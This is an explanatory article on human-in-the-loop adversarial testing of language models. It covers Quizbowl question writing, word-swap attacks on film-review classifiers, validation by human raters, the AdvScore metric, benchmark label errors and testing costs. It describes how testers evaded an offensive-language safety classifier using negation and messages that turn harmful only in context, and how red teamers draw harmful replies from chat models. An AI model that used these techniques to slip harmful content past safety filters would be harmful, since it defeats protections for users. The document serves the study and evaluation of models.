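# Human-in-the-loop adversarial testing of language models: how it works, what it costs, and how testers' beliefs limit it

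## How a person tests a model by editing its input

In human-in-the-loop adversarial testing, a person looks for mistakes in a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to classify text, answer questions or continue a passage. The person writes or edits an input, checks the model's output, and edits again until the model gets something wrong that other people still get right. Researchers do this to learn what a model cannot do, to collect hard questions for benchmarks, and to gather examples for further training. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes testers on the web platform of the same name as looking for inputs that the model will misclassify "but that another person will not". Without the requirement that another person get the input right, the task would be trivial, because anyone can make a question-answering program fail by asking a question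 that has no answer.

One reason to edit a model's input is that ordinary tests can make the model look better than it is. The test items usually come from the same source as the training data, so they share its accidental patterns. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model has to say whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in the pairs where it does follow. A model can score well by relying on that pattern, and more test items from the same source won't expose the problem. A person might expose it by changing one word and seeing the answer flip.

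### The basic terms

The *target model* is the model being tested. The *tester* is the person who tries to make it fail (papers also say annotator, author, adversary or red teamer). *Validators* are other people, with no incentive to fool the model, who judge whether the edited input still has a clear right answer.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to change single words in film reviews until a classifier classified a negative review as positive, or the reverse. The *label* of an input is its right answer, here "positive" or "negative". The classifier returned its own label along with its *confidence*, the probability it assigned to that label. For one review, which called the film dreadful and boring, the confidence started at 99.76%. The worker changed a word,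 submitted the text, and saw the new confidence. Each submission is called a *query*.

These workers had *black-box* access, meaning they saw the model's output but not its parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. An attacker with white-box access can read those too. When a worker got the classifier to give the wrong label, the result was an *apparent failure*. It becomes a *valid failure* only if validators agree that the review still reads the way it did before the edits. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted inputs on which the tester made the model fail, and in this experiment it was 48.8% of 170 reviews. That figure counts apparent failures, so validation can lower it but not raise it.

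### The loop, step by step

Projects differ in their rules, but nearly all of them run through the same sequence.

1. The tester chooses an input. It may be an existing text, like the film reviews, or a blank page with a fixed answer to write towards. Kiela and colleagues tried both for sentiment and found that people who started from a real review sentence produced more varied language than people who wrote from nothing.
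2. The tester forms a guess about where the model is weak. The guess comes out of the tester's *mental model*, meaning the tester's beliefs about how the target model works and where it will fail. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, give a simple one: a crude sentiment classifier may treat "mad" as a bad word wherever it turns up.
3. The tester edits the text to exploit the guess while keeping the right answer fixed. "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still praise.
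4. The tester submits the edited text to the target model. This is the query.
5. The tester reads the feedback. Some interfaces return a bare right or wrong. Others add the confidence, a list of the model's next-best answers, or *saliency*, a score for how much each word contributed to the output, which usually appears as coloured highlighting.
6. The tester edits again or gives up. Mozes and colleagues required at least 15 rounds of substitutions per review. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, allowed two tries for each point a tester could win.
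7. The apparent failures go to validators, who keep some and throw out the rest.

The loop is a search, and the second step steers it. A weakness that no tester suspects will come to light only by accident.

### Fixed test sets, automated attacks and contrast sets

A fixed test set is written once and contains the same items for every model. In human-in-the-loop testing, the items depend on the target model, because the tester keeps whatever that model got wrong. The failure rates of two models tested in separate rounds therefore can't be compared directly. The advantage is that the test gets harder as models improve, while a fixed set can become too easy. Kiela and colleagues give the example of GLUE, a well-known suite of language tasks that had become too easy for models within a year of its release. In practice the two methods overlap, since most projects end by turning the failures they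 collected into a fixed test set for others to use.

An *automated attack* runs a similar search without a person choosing each edit. TextFooler, one of the programs Mozes and colleagues compared with their workers, ranks words by how much they affect the classifier's decision, then replaces them with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech until the classifier's label changes. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes a version for current language models. A program rewrites a starting prompt and sends it to the target model. Three judge models label the response as a failure or not, and a further judge settles disagreements. The program tries again up to five times. People wrote the 45 starting prompts but do not intervene after that.

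Programs can make many queries. Some of the attacks in the film-review study needed thousands per text, while the workers needed 10.9 on average. But programs do badly when the text is dense and every detail matters. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) tested an automatic paraphraser on short sentences from quiz questions, and only six of 200 paraphrases kept all the original information. The paraphraser turned a clue asking for Percy Shelley's elegy on the death of John Keats into an ungrammatical line about the death of Percy Shelley.

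Contrast sets resemble adversarial inputs, but their edits change the right answer. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits of this kind. One item pairs a photograph of two chow dogs with a sentence that describes them correctly. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false, so a model that still answers "true" is wrong. An adversarial edit is meant to change the model's answer while the right answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their sets. They also kept models out of the editing process, arguing that an expert who watches a model's output will drift towards the oddities of that model. This is a fair objection to putting a model in the loop, and the quiz experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives some idea of how much it matters.

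### A worked case: quiz questions

Quizbowl is a competition between school and university teams. A moderator reads out a paragraph-long question whose clues run from obscure to obvious, and the first player to know the answer interrupts, or "buzzes". Wallace and colleagues recruited testers from the people who write these questions for tournaments. These testers already knew how to make a question hard but fair, and few other kinds of text have so many skilled writers available to recruit.

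In the first round, the testers wrote questions to fool a retrieval system, which matches the words of a question against an index of text. In the second, they targeted either that system or a neural model, a network that reads the question word by word and picks one of about 25,000 possible answers. As a tester typed, the screen showed the target model's five best guesses and where in the question it first had the right answer. The testers tried to make the model answer incorrectly or, failing that, get the right answer only late in the question. There was no time limit, and testers who couldn't fool the model could give up and submit the question as it was.

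Wallace and colleagues describe how a tester might write the opening of a question on Johannes Brahms. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed "this composer" the pieces on which he based his "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". The system answers correctly by the word "composer", before the draft mentions the variations. The tester notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the second draft replaces it with a reference to the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. It also names the theme, "Chorale St. Antoni", and adds that Ignaz Pleyel may have written it. After these edits, the system guesses Chopin instead of Brahms.

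The tester's second sentence says that the composer spends a summer in Tutzing and turns the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". The system identifies Brahms when it reaches "Variations on a Theme". The tester then puts the title back into German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", and the system fails to identify him. Someone who knows the piece will probably recognise it under either title. Both edits remove a string of words that the system could tie directly to Brahms and keep the facts that a person would use, without relying on a typo or a trick of grammar.

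The highlighting on the tester's screen came from a saliency calculation. For the neural model the score of the $i$-th word was

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\cdot v_i$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for its answer, which can be thought of as its confidence, $w_i$ is the word, and $v_i$ is the vector of 300 numbers that represents the word inside the model. The derivative $\partial f/\partial v_i$ measures how fast $f$ changes as each of those numbers changes. Multiplying each rate of change by the corresponding number in $v_i$ and adding the results estimates $f(v_i) - f(0)$, the confidence that would be lost if the vector were all zeros, which is close to deleting the word. A high score means that the answer depends heavily on that word. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it assumes $f$ keeps changing at its current rate, so it can be inaccurate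 for a change as large as removing a whole word. However, one calculation scores every word, whereas deleting words one by one would require a separate run of the model for each. The calculation needs the model's internals, so the testers' access wasn't strictly black-box, even though they saw only colours. For the retrieval system, the search engine marked the words that had matched its index.

One tester edited a question about conic sections by deleting the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" and adding a formula for the cone, and the retrieval system changed its answer to "sphere". The tester called the formula an area, but it gives the cone's volume, the kind of error validators are meant to catch. Another tester used the highlighting to guide repeated edits to a question about the politician Huey Long, but gave up without changing the neural model's answer.

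The project collected 1,213 questions from 115 authors, 807 of them written against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural model. To check that people could still answer them, Wallace and colleagues mixed sixty of the new questions with sixty from a national high school championship and read them to current and former college players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the standard ones, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.16). They also buzzed earlier on the new questions, with 41.6% of the text still unread, compared with 28.3% on the standard ones, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. So the new questions were no harder, at least for Quizbowl players. The only evidence that people can answer the questions nobody played is that they went through the same submission process.

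The new questions were much harder for the models. The cleanest measure comes from a deep averaging network, a simple neural model that averages the vectors of all the words in a question, because no tester had seen its output. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.1% on the regular test set to 32.4% on the first round of new ones. Models also did worse in live matches. A system from the company Studio Ousia, the best Quizbowl program of its day, beat a team of experts 475–200 on regular questions in 2017, but lost 300–30 to a comparable team on forty questions written against the retrieval system. Forty questions is a small sample, but the change from a 275-point win to a 270-point loss is too large to be luck. At a second, larger event, seven human teams played various models on more than 400 questions written against the neural model, and the humans won every match.

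Wallace and colleagues used the edit logs of 100 questions to identify the testers' techniques. Some questions involved more than one. The most common technique was paraphrase (38%), followed by clues that appeared nowhere in the training data (26%) and clues that need several steps of reasoning (25%). In one question that needed several steps, the model had to name the man honoured by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech took place. The correct answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the model answered Martin Luther King Jr.

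Questions written to fool the retrieval system also fooled the neural models, but questions written to fool the neural model did little harm to the retrieval system. Wallace and colleagues suggest that this is because testers had to remove telling names to beat a system that matches words, and every model does worse without those names. The overlap of names with the training questions fell to 0.35 in these questions, from 0.46 in regular ones. It hardly moved (0.44) in questions written against the neural model, because a change of phrasing or an unfamiliar clue was often enough to fool it. In one case, a clue about "the history of shaving" (a joke name for a poster of Communist leaders, from bearded Marx to clean-shaven Mao) stopped the neural model from recognising Tiananmen Square from a later clue that had previously been enough. The retrieval system mostly ignores words it cannot match,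 so such clues have little effect on it. The explanation fits the numbers, though no experiment tested it directly. If it holds, Gardner and colleagues were half right, because some of the weaknesses a tester finds are specific to the model being tested and others are shared by many models.

The models in these tests are now out of date. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the questions by measuring how much better skilled people do on them than skilled models. Of the four datasets compared, this one was the most adversarial in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. People still did better on it than models in 2024, when it scored 0.13. Two of the other datasets had fallen below zero, meaning that models now did better on them than people. A successor that Sung and colleagues built with a similar interface scored 0.31.

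### From contests to benchmarks

The idea of setting breakers against builders came from computer security. In a 2016 contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It, teams wrote secure programs and attacked each other's. Ettinger and colleagues applied the idea to language in 2017. Builders submitted sentiment classifiers, and breakers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, hoping that a classifier would get one right and the other wrong. The breakers had seen the classifiers' output on a sample of data but got no live response to their own edits, and some of their labels were questionable enough that the organisers recommended outside validation in future. Wallace and colleagues added live feedback. Dinan and colleagues automated the repair stage and ran the cycle several times, and Adversarial NLI and then Dynabench made repeated rounds a standard way of collecting data. By 2022 safety researchers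 were using the same loop. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes contractors who edited story snippets in a web page until a classifier's score dropped below 0.05, even though they judged that the text described an injury. With a chat model, the tester writes prompts to draw out a harmful reply, and someone judges the reply, usually with no single right answer to compare it with. This open-ended probing is called *red teaming*.

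Dinan and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining a classifier for offensive language made it harder to fool, but testers did better again when the test moved to dialogue. Testers scored a point for each message that they considered offensive and the classifier labelled safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on these messages after every thousand successes. Out of a possible five points, testers averaged 4.56 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the offensive messages that people wrote with no classifier to beat, but in 1.2% of those from the third round, where testers relied more on negation. Dialogue then allowed a new kind of attack, in which a message looks harmless until it is read in context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" can be a reply to someone asking whether to hurt themselves. In this setting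 the average rose to 2.89, even though the classifier had already been through three rounds.

In 2025 and 2026, the method appears most visibly in the making of difficult benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had specialists write questions and rejected any that leading models could answer. The rest went through two stages of human review, which left 2,500 questions. The models were used more to screen submissions than to help writers edit them. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, stays closer to the original loop. Its website lets question writers try a draft on four models and awards more points when more of them fail. Reviewers then check each question for missing assumptions or thin reasoning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) continues the Quizbowl work, using questions written this way for tournaments in which 23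 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. It aimed for questions that neither the players nor the agents could easily answer alone.

*WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to pictures. For each of 2,000 images, a tester drafted a multiple-choice question, tried it on several frontier models, and revised it until at least one of them answered wrongly. The testers switched to stronger models as they came out, so the last 542 questions were tested on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the earliest on their predecessors. One wrong answer was enough to admit a question even if every other model got it right, which helps to explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 15 models evaluated, could still score 64.0%. Yin and colleagues then reviewed the questions by hand in several rounds, because a model will also fail a question that is ambiguous, has two right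 answers or misdescribes the picture.

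## Fooling the model without fooling people

Validators enforce a condition that has a short formal statement. Let $f(x)$ be the target model's answer to an input $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the answer people give. The tester starts from an input whose right answer is $y$, which the model and people both get right, and edits it into $x'$. The result is a valid failure if

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad h(x') = y.$$

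One query is enough to check the first half, but the second half needs people, and $h$ doesn't specify how many to ask, what they have to know, or what to do when they disagree. If the second half doesn't hold, the model may have been right. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler, the word-replacing program. TextFooler changed a line of praise, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and most readers probably would too.

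Researchers first studied adversarial examples in image classification, where it is easy to keep an edit from fooling people. A program can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, so people give the edited picture the same label as the original. Researchers can keep the changes that small by capping the numerical distance between the two pictures. Text has no equivalent, because even a one-character change is visible. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* gives the example of changing "movie" to "mov1e", which may fool a classifier but which any reader will notice. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a review. So anyone who edits text has to decide which properties of the original to preserve, and then ask people whether the edited text still has them.

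### Four demands on an edit

Researchers often treat at least four requirements as one when they ask for edits that "preserve meaning and read naturally": the right answer stays the same, the meaning stays the same, the text reads naturally, and readers don't suspect tampering. The formal condition includes only the first.

Rewording a text without changing its meaning usually leaves the right answer the same, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" would keep the meaning but change the right answer. The right answer can also stay the same when the meaning changes. In the film-review experiment by Mozes and colleagues, one reviewer complained of "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen, and a program called SememePSO changed "dullest" to "deepest". People who read the whole altered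 review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was just as scathing. The classifier labelled it positive, which is a valid failure by the formal condition, despite the change in meaning.

Similarly, a sentence can be worded naturally and still look suspicious. Morris and colleagues give two altered versions of a line of Shakespeare. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" is ungrammatical, though its meaning is clear. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is fluent enough, but a reader who expects Shakespeare will suspect that someone has altered it. Even unaltered text can look suspicious. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, re-examined the votes that Morris and colleagues had collected. Five of ten judges had taken a genuine review line, about "a formula family tearjerker told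 with a heavy irish brogue", for computer-altered, and its edited version also got five votes.

How much each demand matters depends on the purpose. A phishing email has to pass the spam filter and then look plausible to its victim, so avoiding suspicion is crucial. Someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter only needs readers to still understand the insult. A tester who wants to know what a model can't do isn't deceiving anyone, so suspicion hardly matters and the right answer matters most. Naturalness matters more than suspicion but less than the right answer. If people can still read a garbled sentence, a model that gets it wrong has failed, but the failure is weaker evidence of how the model handles ordinary text.

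### How people read the edits that programs make

Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits made by two programs, TextFooler and GENETIC, had kept the meaning of the text. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GENETIC 2.70. The researchers then required TextFooler's replacement words to be much closer in meaning to the originals and the whole text to stay closer too, and they used a grammar checker to reject edits that introduced errors. People now agreed, on average, that the edits kept the meaning. But the attack success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, because most of the original successes had depended on edits that the stricter rules excluded. This fall overstates the problem for testers who only need the right answer to stay the same, since some of the excluded edits would not have changed it.

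In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews, some original and some edited by one of nine programs, and asked whether each was positive or negative. People gave the expected label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the edited texts. The edits account for the difference of about 17 points. Ordinary disagreement between readers and a dataset's labels accounts for the other 11 points or so. The results also varied widely by program. For BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to propose replacement words, people gave the expected label 55.4% of the time, not much better than guessing. For TextFooler the rate was 85.9%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate for the originals.

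The same people suspected that a computer was involved in 60.33% of the edited texts and 21.43% of the originals. Among the edited texts, they suspected 86.8% of those whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

A single percentage for suspicion is unreliable, however, because it depends on which scores count as suspicion. Tonni and colleagues used a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Edited texts averaged 2.42 and originals 2.05, both on the human side of the midpoint. If only the top two scores count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the edited texts. If every score except the lowest counts, they suspected 71% of the edited texts but also 61% of the originals. Three readers scored each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on only 43.

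These studies concern programs that swap words or characters. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* warns that the fluent text language models now write may arouse much less suspicion. That is plausible, but the human checks on newer attacks are often small. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which uses a language model to generate adversarial text, reports that its sentences kept their meaning and sounded more natural, based on four people rating 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets.

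### People against programs on film reviews

Programs often damage the text they edit, so Mozes and colleagues tested whether people, who understand what they are editing, would do better. The target model was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they had trained further on IMDb film reviews. It classified 93.8% of the test reviews correctly. The 43 workers, like the programs, could replace words but not add or delete any. Their screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier.

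The workers did four exercises. They wrote a review, then wrote another to fool the classifier. In the third exercise, they swapped words in existing reviews without having to preserve the meaning or grammar, and succeeded 86% of the time. In the fourth, they had to preserve both, and their success rate on the 170 reviews fell to 49%. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the drop, because they did this exercise last, though tiredness might have contributed. Researchers in language processing also tried the fourth exercise and did worse than the workers.

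Mozes and colleagues then recruited 120 other people to rate the sentiment of the texts and 120 more to rate how natural they sounded, with three or four ratings per text. They counted a text as negative if its average sentiment rating was below the midpoint of the five-point scale and positive if it was above, and dropped 80 texts that averaged exactly the midpoint. The raters seem to have been reliable, since their scores for the unedited reviews correlated at 0.89 with the original labels. Only 58% of the workers' successful edits kept the sentiment of the review, a lower share than for any of the programs.

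| Who edited the reviews | Fooled the classifier | Of those, kept the sentiment | Valid failures (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| GENETIC | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. For people, 0.488 × 0.58 = 0.283, or about 48 of the 170 reviews. For TextFooler, 0.994 × 0.93 = 0.924, or about 157. These are estimates because they assume the dropped texts would have divided the same way as the rest. People ranked ahead of GENETIC and BAE before validation but last after it.

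One likely reason is that TextFooler not only chooses replacement words of similar meaning but also measures whether the meaning of the whole text has drifted. The workers were told to preserve the meaning, but nothing enforced this. Their screen showed immediately when the classifier's answer had flipped, but not when the review's actual sentiment had changed. The words they chose to replace probably mattered too.

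TextFooler's 93% is compatible with the poor marks it got from Morris and colleagues, who asked whether the meaning had survived. The 93% comes from Mozes and colleagues, who asked whether the review was still negative or positive overall. IMDb reviews are long, and TextFooler replaced about 8% of the words, which usually leaves plenty of evidence of the writer's opinion.

People did about as well as the programs on the other demands. Among the successful edits that kept the sentiment, Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between the workers' texts and those of any program. The workers introduced new grammatical errors in 34.7% of their texts, compared with 56.5% for TextFooler, 92.4% for BAE and 22.4% for SememePSO. The workers' best edits were subtle. In the review about the dullest movie, a worker changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "dullest"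 to "simplest". The classifier then labelled the review positive, while raters found it clearly negative and almost as natural as before.

People have done better at this in another task. The Quizbowl writers recruited by Wallace and colleagues could rewrite whole clues, and players answered their questions as well as ordinary ones. It isn't clear whether the writers' skill, the different task or the looser rules made the difference. Mozes and colleagues suspect the rules, because replacing single words may be an unrealistic restriction even for people, and they suggest that future work should allow changes to whole phrases.

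### Measuring how much harder a question is for models

A rater can say whether a review is still negative, and most people will agree. Questions are less clear-cut, because some people know the answer and others don't. Sung and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score, AdvScore, for how much harder a question is for models than for people. It relies on *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from a record of who answered what correctly. Here people and models sit the same test. The probability that test-taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

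$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the test-taker's skill and $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The third quantity, $\gamma_j$, is the question's *discriminability*, which sets how sharply the probability rises with skill. Sung and colleagues compare "Who founded Tbilisi?" with "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Tbilisi or Atlanta. Equal numbers of people might get each one wrong. But skilled people do better on the first, whereas skill doesn't help much with the second, so its $\gamma_j$ is close to zero.

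The score is built from three parts. The main one is the margin $\mu_j$. Take the people who are above average among people and find their mean skill $\beta^H$, then do the same for the models to get $\beta^M$. The margin is the difference between their chances of answering correctly:

$$\mu_j = \sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta^H - \theta_j)\big) - \sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta^M - \theta_j)\big).$$

Next comes a discount $\delta_j$ for disagreement among experts. It takes the people at least one standard deviation above the human average and measures how far their predicted chances spread around the mean. Last is a bonus $\kappa_j$ for questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Sung and colleagues define it as $1 - e^{-T_j}$, where $T_j$ is the total information that the question gives about skill:

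$$T_j = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \gamma_j^2\, p(1-p)\, d\beta.$$

The slope of $p$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\gamma_j\,p(1-p)$, and $p$ rises from 0 to 1 over the whole range, so for positive $\gamma_j$ the integral is simply $\gamma_j$. The bonus is therefore a rescaled version of discriminability that stays between 0 and 1. The full formula is

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

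and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. A positive score means that skilled people have the advantage.

| Dataset | Margin $\mu$ | Disagreement $\delta$ | Discriminability $\kappa$ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (the new questions by Sung and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Quizbowl questions from Wallace and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (true-or-false claims) | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
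| Bamboogle (two-step general knowledge) | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

The margins are smaller than one might expect from adversarial questions. On AdvQA, a skilled person was 17 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than a skilled model, and the bonus accounts for much of the final 0.31. "Skilled" means above the average of the people or models that took part. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3 but none later than 2024, so the scores would have to be recalculated for current models.

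The discount may also be a poor way to detect ambiguity. If $\gamma_j$ is near zero, as Sung and colleagues expect for an ambiguous question, the formula gives every expert a chance of about 50%, so the measured disagreement falls to almost zero. The question still scores close to zero, but only because its margin also falls to almost zero. Meanwhile, the discount lowers the score of a clear question that is hard enough to separate the good experts from the very good ones.

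In practice, people still had to read the questions. One AdvQA question asks for the colour of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. Two-thirds of the people and 8% of the models gave the expected answer, orange. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that the sky has several colours, yet the question scored 0.188. Most of the quality control happened before scoring. The writers submitted 399 questions, and 182 were left after an editor and the players raised objections.

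### When people disagree, or only experts can judge

A validator who disagrees with the tester may have been careless, may have read an ambiguous question differently, or may be right. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found all three behind the human scores on well-known language benchmarks. On one reading task with two possible answers per item, people were wrong 18.2% of the time, and nobody had recorded what they were paid. Another task paid $3.60 an hour. Some answer keys were also wrong. One question was whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer marked correct was yes, although the passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A careful reader will be marked wrong on such a question, while a model can match the key by picking up accidental patterns in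 the training data.

The usual remedy is a majority vote, which treats a three-to-two split in the same way as a unanimous verdict. A project can instead discard the disputed items, as Sung and colleagues did, or keep them under a separate label. The choice matters more as models improve, for a reason that Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses in a simple formula. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all items have a wrong answer key, the model fails a share $c$ of those, and it fails a share $f$ of all items. Then the share of its failures that have a wrong key is

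$$\pi_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Suppose 2% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a weak model and a strong model each fail 90% of those. If the weak model fails 60% of all questions, the bad questions account for only 3% of its failures. If the strong model fails 5%, they account for 36%, because it fails far fewer of the valid questions.

Guo measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs whose labels other people have since rechecked. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. By the formula, about 21% of the mislabelled images ended up in that group, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. These numbers won't carry over to text, because they come from images and no tester was editing them. But two of Guo's other results suggest that human care helps.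 For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images after a classifier had failed on them, and about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote about pictures to fool a model, had fewer disputed answers than an ordinary set, although Guo had expected more.

Language benchmarks show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that, on most of the older benchmarks it examined, more than half of the models' remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. The rest were real mistakes by the models, including some on questions that people would find easy.

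Humanity's Last Exam is a harder case, because most people can't answer its questions. Here $h(x')$ is the verdict of a few specialists, who often see the proposed answer before they judge it. That is a weaker check than answering blind, as the film-review raters did. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was physically impossible or otherwise wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the reasoning separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and an internal panel made the final decision, passing 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the flawed questions, which yielded 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 were still uncertain.

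Some of those 1,143 questions had wrong answers, while others lacked a necessary condition or had a formatting error that changed the meaning. Where the question or the answer had been wrong, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the corrected version. That supports the corrections, but less strongly than it seems to, because the models' own attempts had helped identify the flawed questions and suggest repairs.

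Models are also taking over some of the validators' work. *LBA* (2026), which describes another word-replacing attack, used GPT-4o alongside human raters to judge whether edited texts had kept their meaning and fluency. That was reasonable because the target was an old classifier, but it is riskier when the target is as capable as the judge, because the two may make the same mistake. *UQ* (2025) shows how lenient such judges could be. It collected questions that nobody had solved, had models answer them, and used other model calls to screen the answers. Answers to 144 questions passed. Human experts or the people who had asked the questions could check 91 of these, and 10 were right.

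## What each failure costs in time and money

Validators raise the cost of testing in two ways: they charge for their work, and they reject some of the apparent failures that testers have already spent time finding. Let $w$ be a tester's hourly pay, $t$ the hours spent on each attempt, $p$ the chance that an attempt produces an apparent failure, $q$ the chance that validators confirm it, and $v$ the pay for everyone who checks one apparent failure. On average, a valid failure costs

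$$C = \frac{wt + pv}{pq} = \frac{wt}{pq} + \frac{v}{q}.$$

Each attempt costs $wt$ in testers' pay and an average of $pv$ in validation, where $p$ is the share of attempts that reach the validators. It yields an average of $pq$ valid failures, so each valid failure costs $wt/(pq)$ in testers' pay and $v/q$ in validation. An attempt can be a single submitted sentence or half an hour's work on one review, as long as $t$ and $p$ use the same definition.

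The film-review experiment gives a value for every term. Mozes and colleagues paid each worker $12.40. Each worker edited four reviews in the exercise that counted, so $wt$ is about $3.10 per review if the practice exercises count as free. The workers' results give $p = 0.488$ and $q = 0.58$. The people who rated sentiment earned £1.50 for 30 texts, or 5 pence per rating. With an average of 3.55 ratings per text, checking one review cost about 18 pence, or roughly 25 cents. So

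$$C = \frac{3.10}{0.488 \times 0.58} + \frac{0.25}{0.58} \approx 10.95 + 0.43 = \$11.38.$$

The validators' pay is only 4% of the total, but their verdicts greatly affect the cost per valid failure. Each apparent failure cost $6.35 in testers' pay, and the cost per valid failure is much higher because the validators rejected 42% of the apparent failures.

Even $11.38 per valid failure is too low, because Mozes and colleagues set the fee assuming the work would take less than an hour. The final exercise alone took 111 minutes on average, so workers earned at most $6.69 an hour. At $12.40 an hour, a valid failure would have cost about $21. But the average may exaggerate the work involved. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, which suggests that a few very long sessions raised the average, and some of those workers may have left the page open while doing something else.

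### Adversarial NLI: three rounds against stronger models

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) recorded how these quantities changed as the target model improved. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They recruited testers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them a short passage and one of three labels: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The testers had to write a statement that deserved that label, given the passage, but that the model would label differently.

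One passage was a news report about a motorcyclist who had collided with a lamppost. The tester wrote "The Lamppost was stationary." Lampposts don't move, so the statement is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither".

After each submission, the tester saw the probability the model gave each label. The tester kept writing statements for the same passage until the model failed or the tester reached the limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder and added a bonus for every failure that validators confirmed.

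Two validators checked each apparent failure. If both agreed with the tester, the failure counted as valid, and if they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie. When two validators agreed on a different label from the tester's, their label replaced it. In one tie, the passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. The tester wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and meant this to be "definitely incorrect". One validator agreed, another chose "neither", and the third sided with the tester. This process seems to have worked well, since an expert who later examined 500 of the examples kept from each round found only 3–4% ambiguous or debatable.

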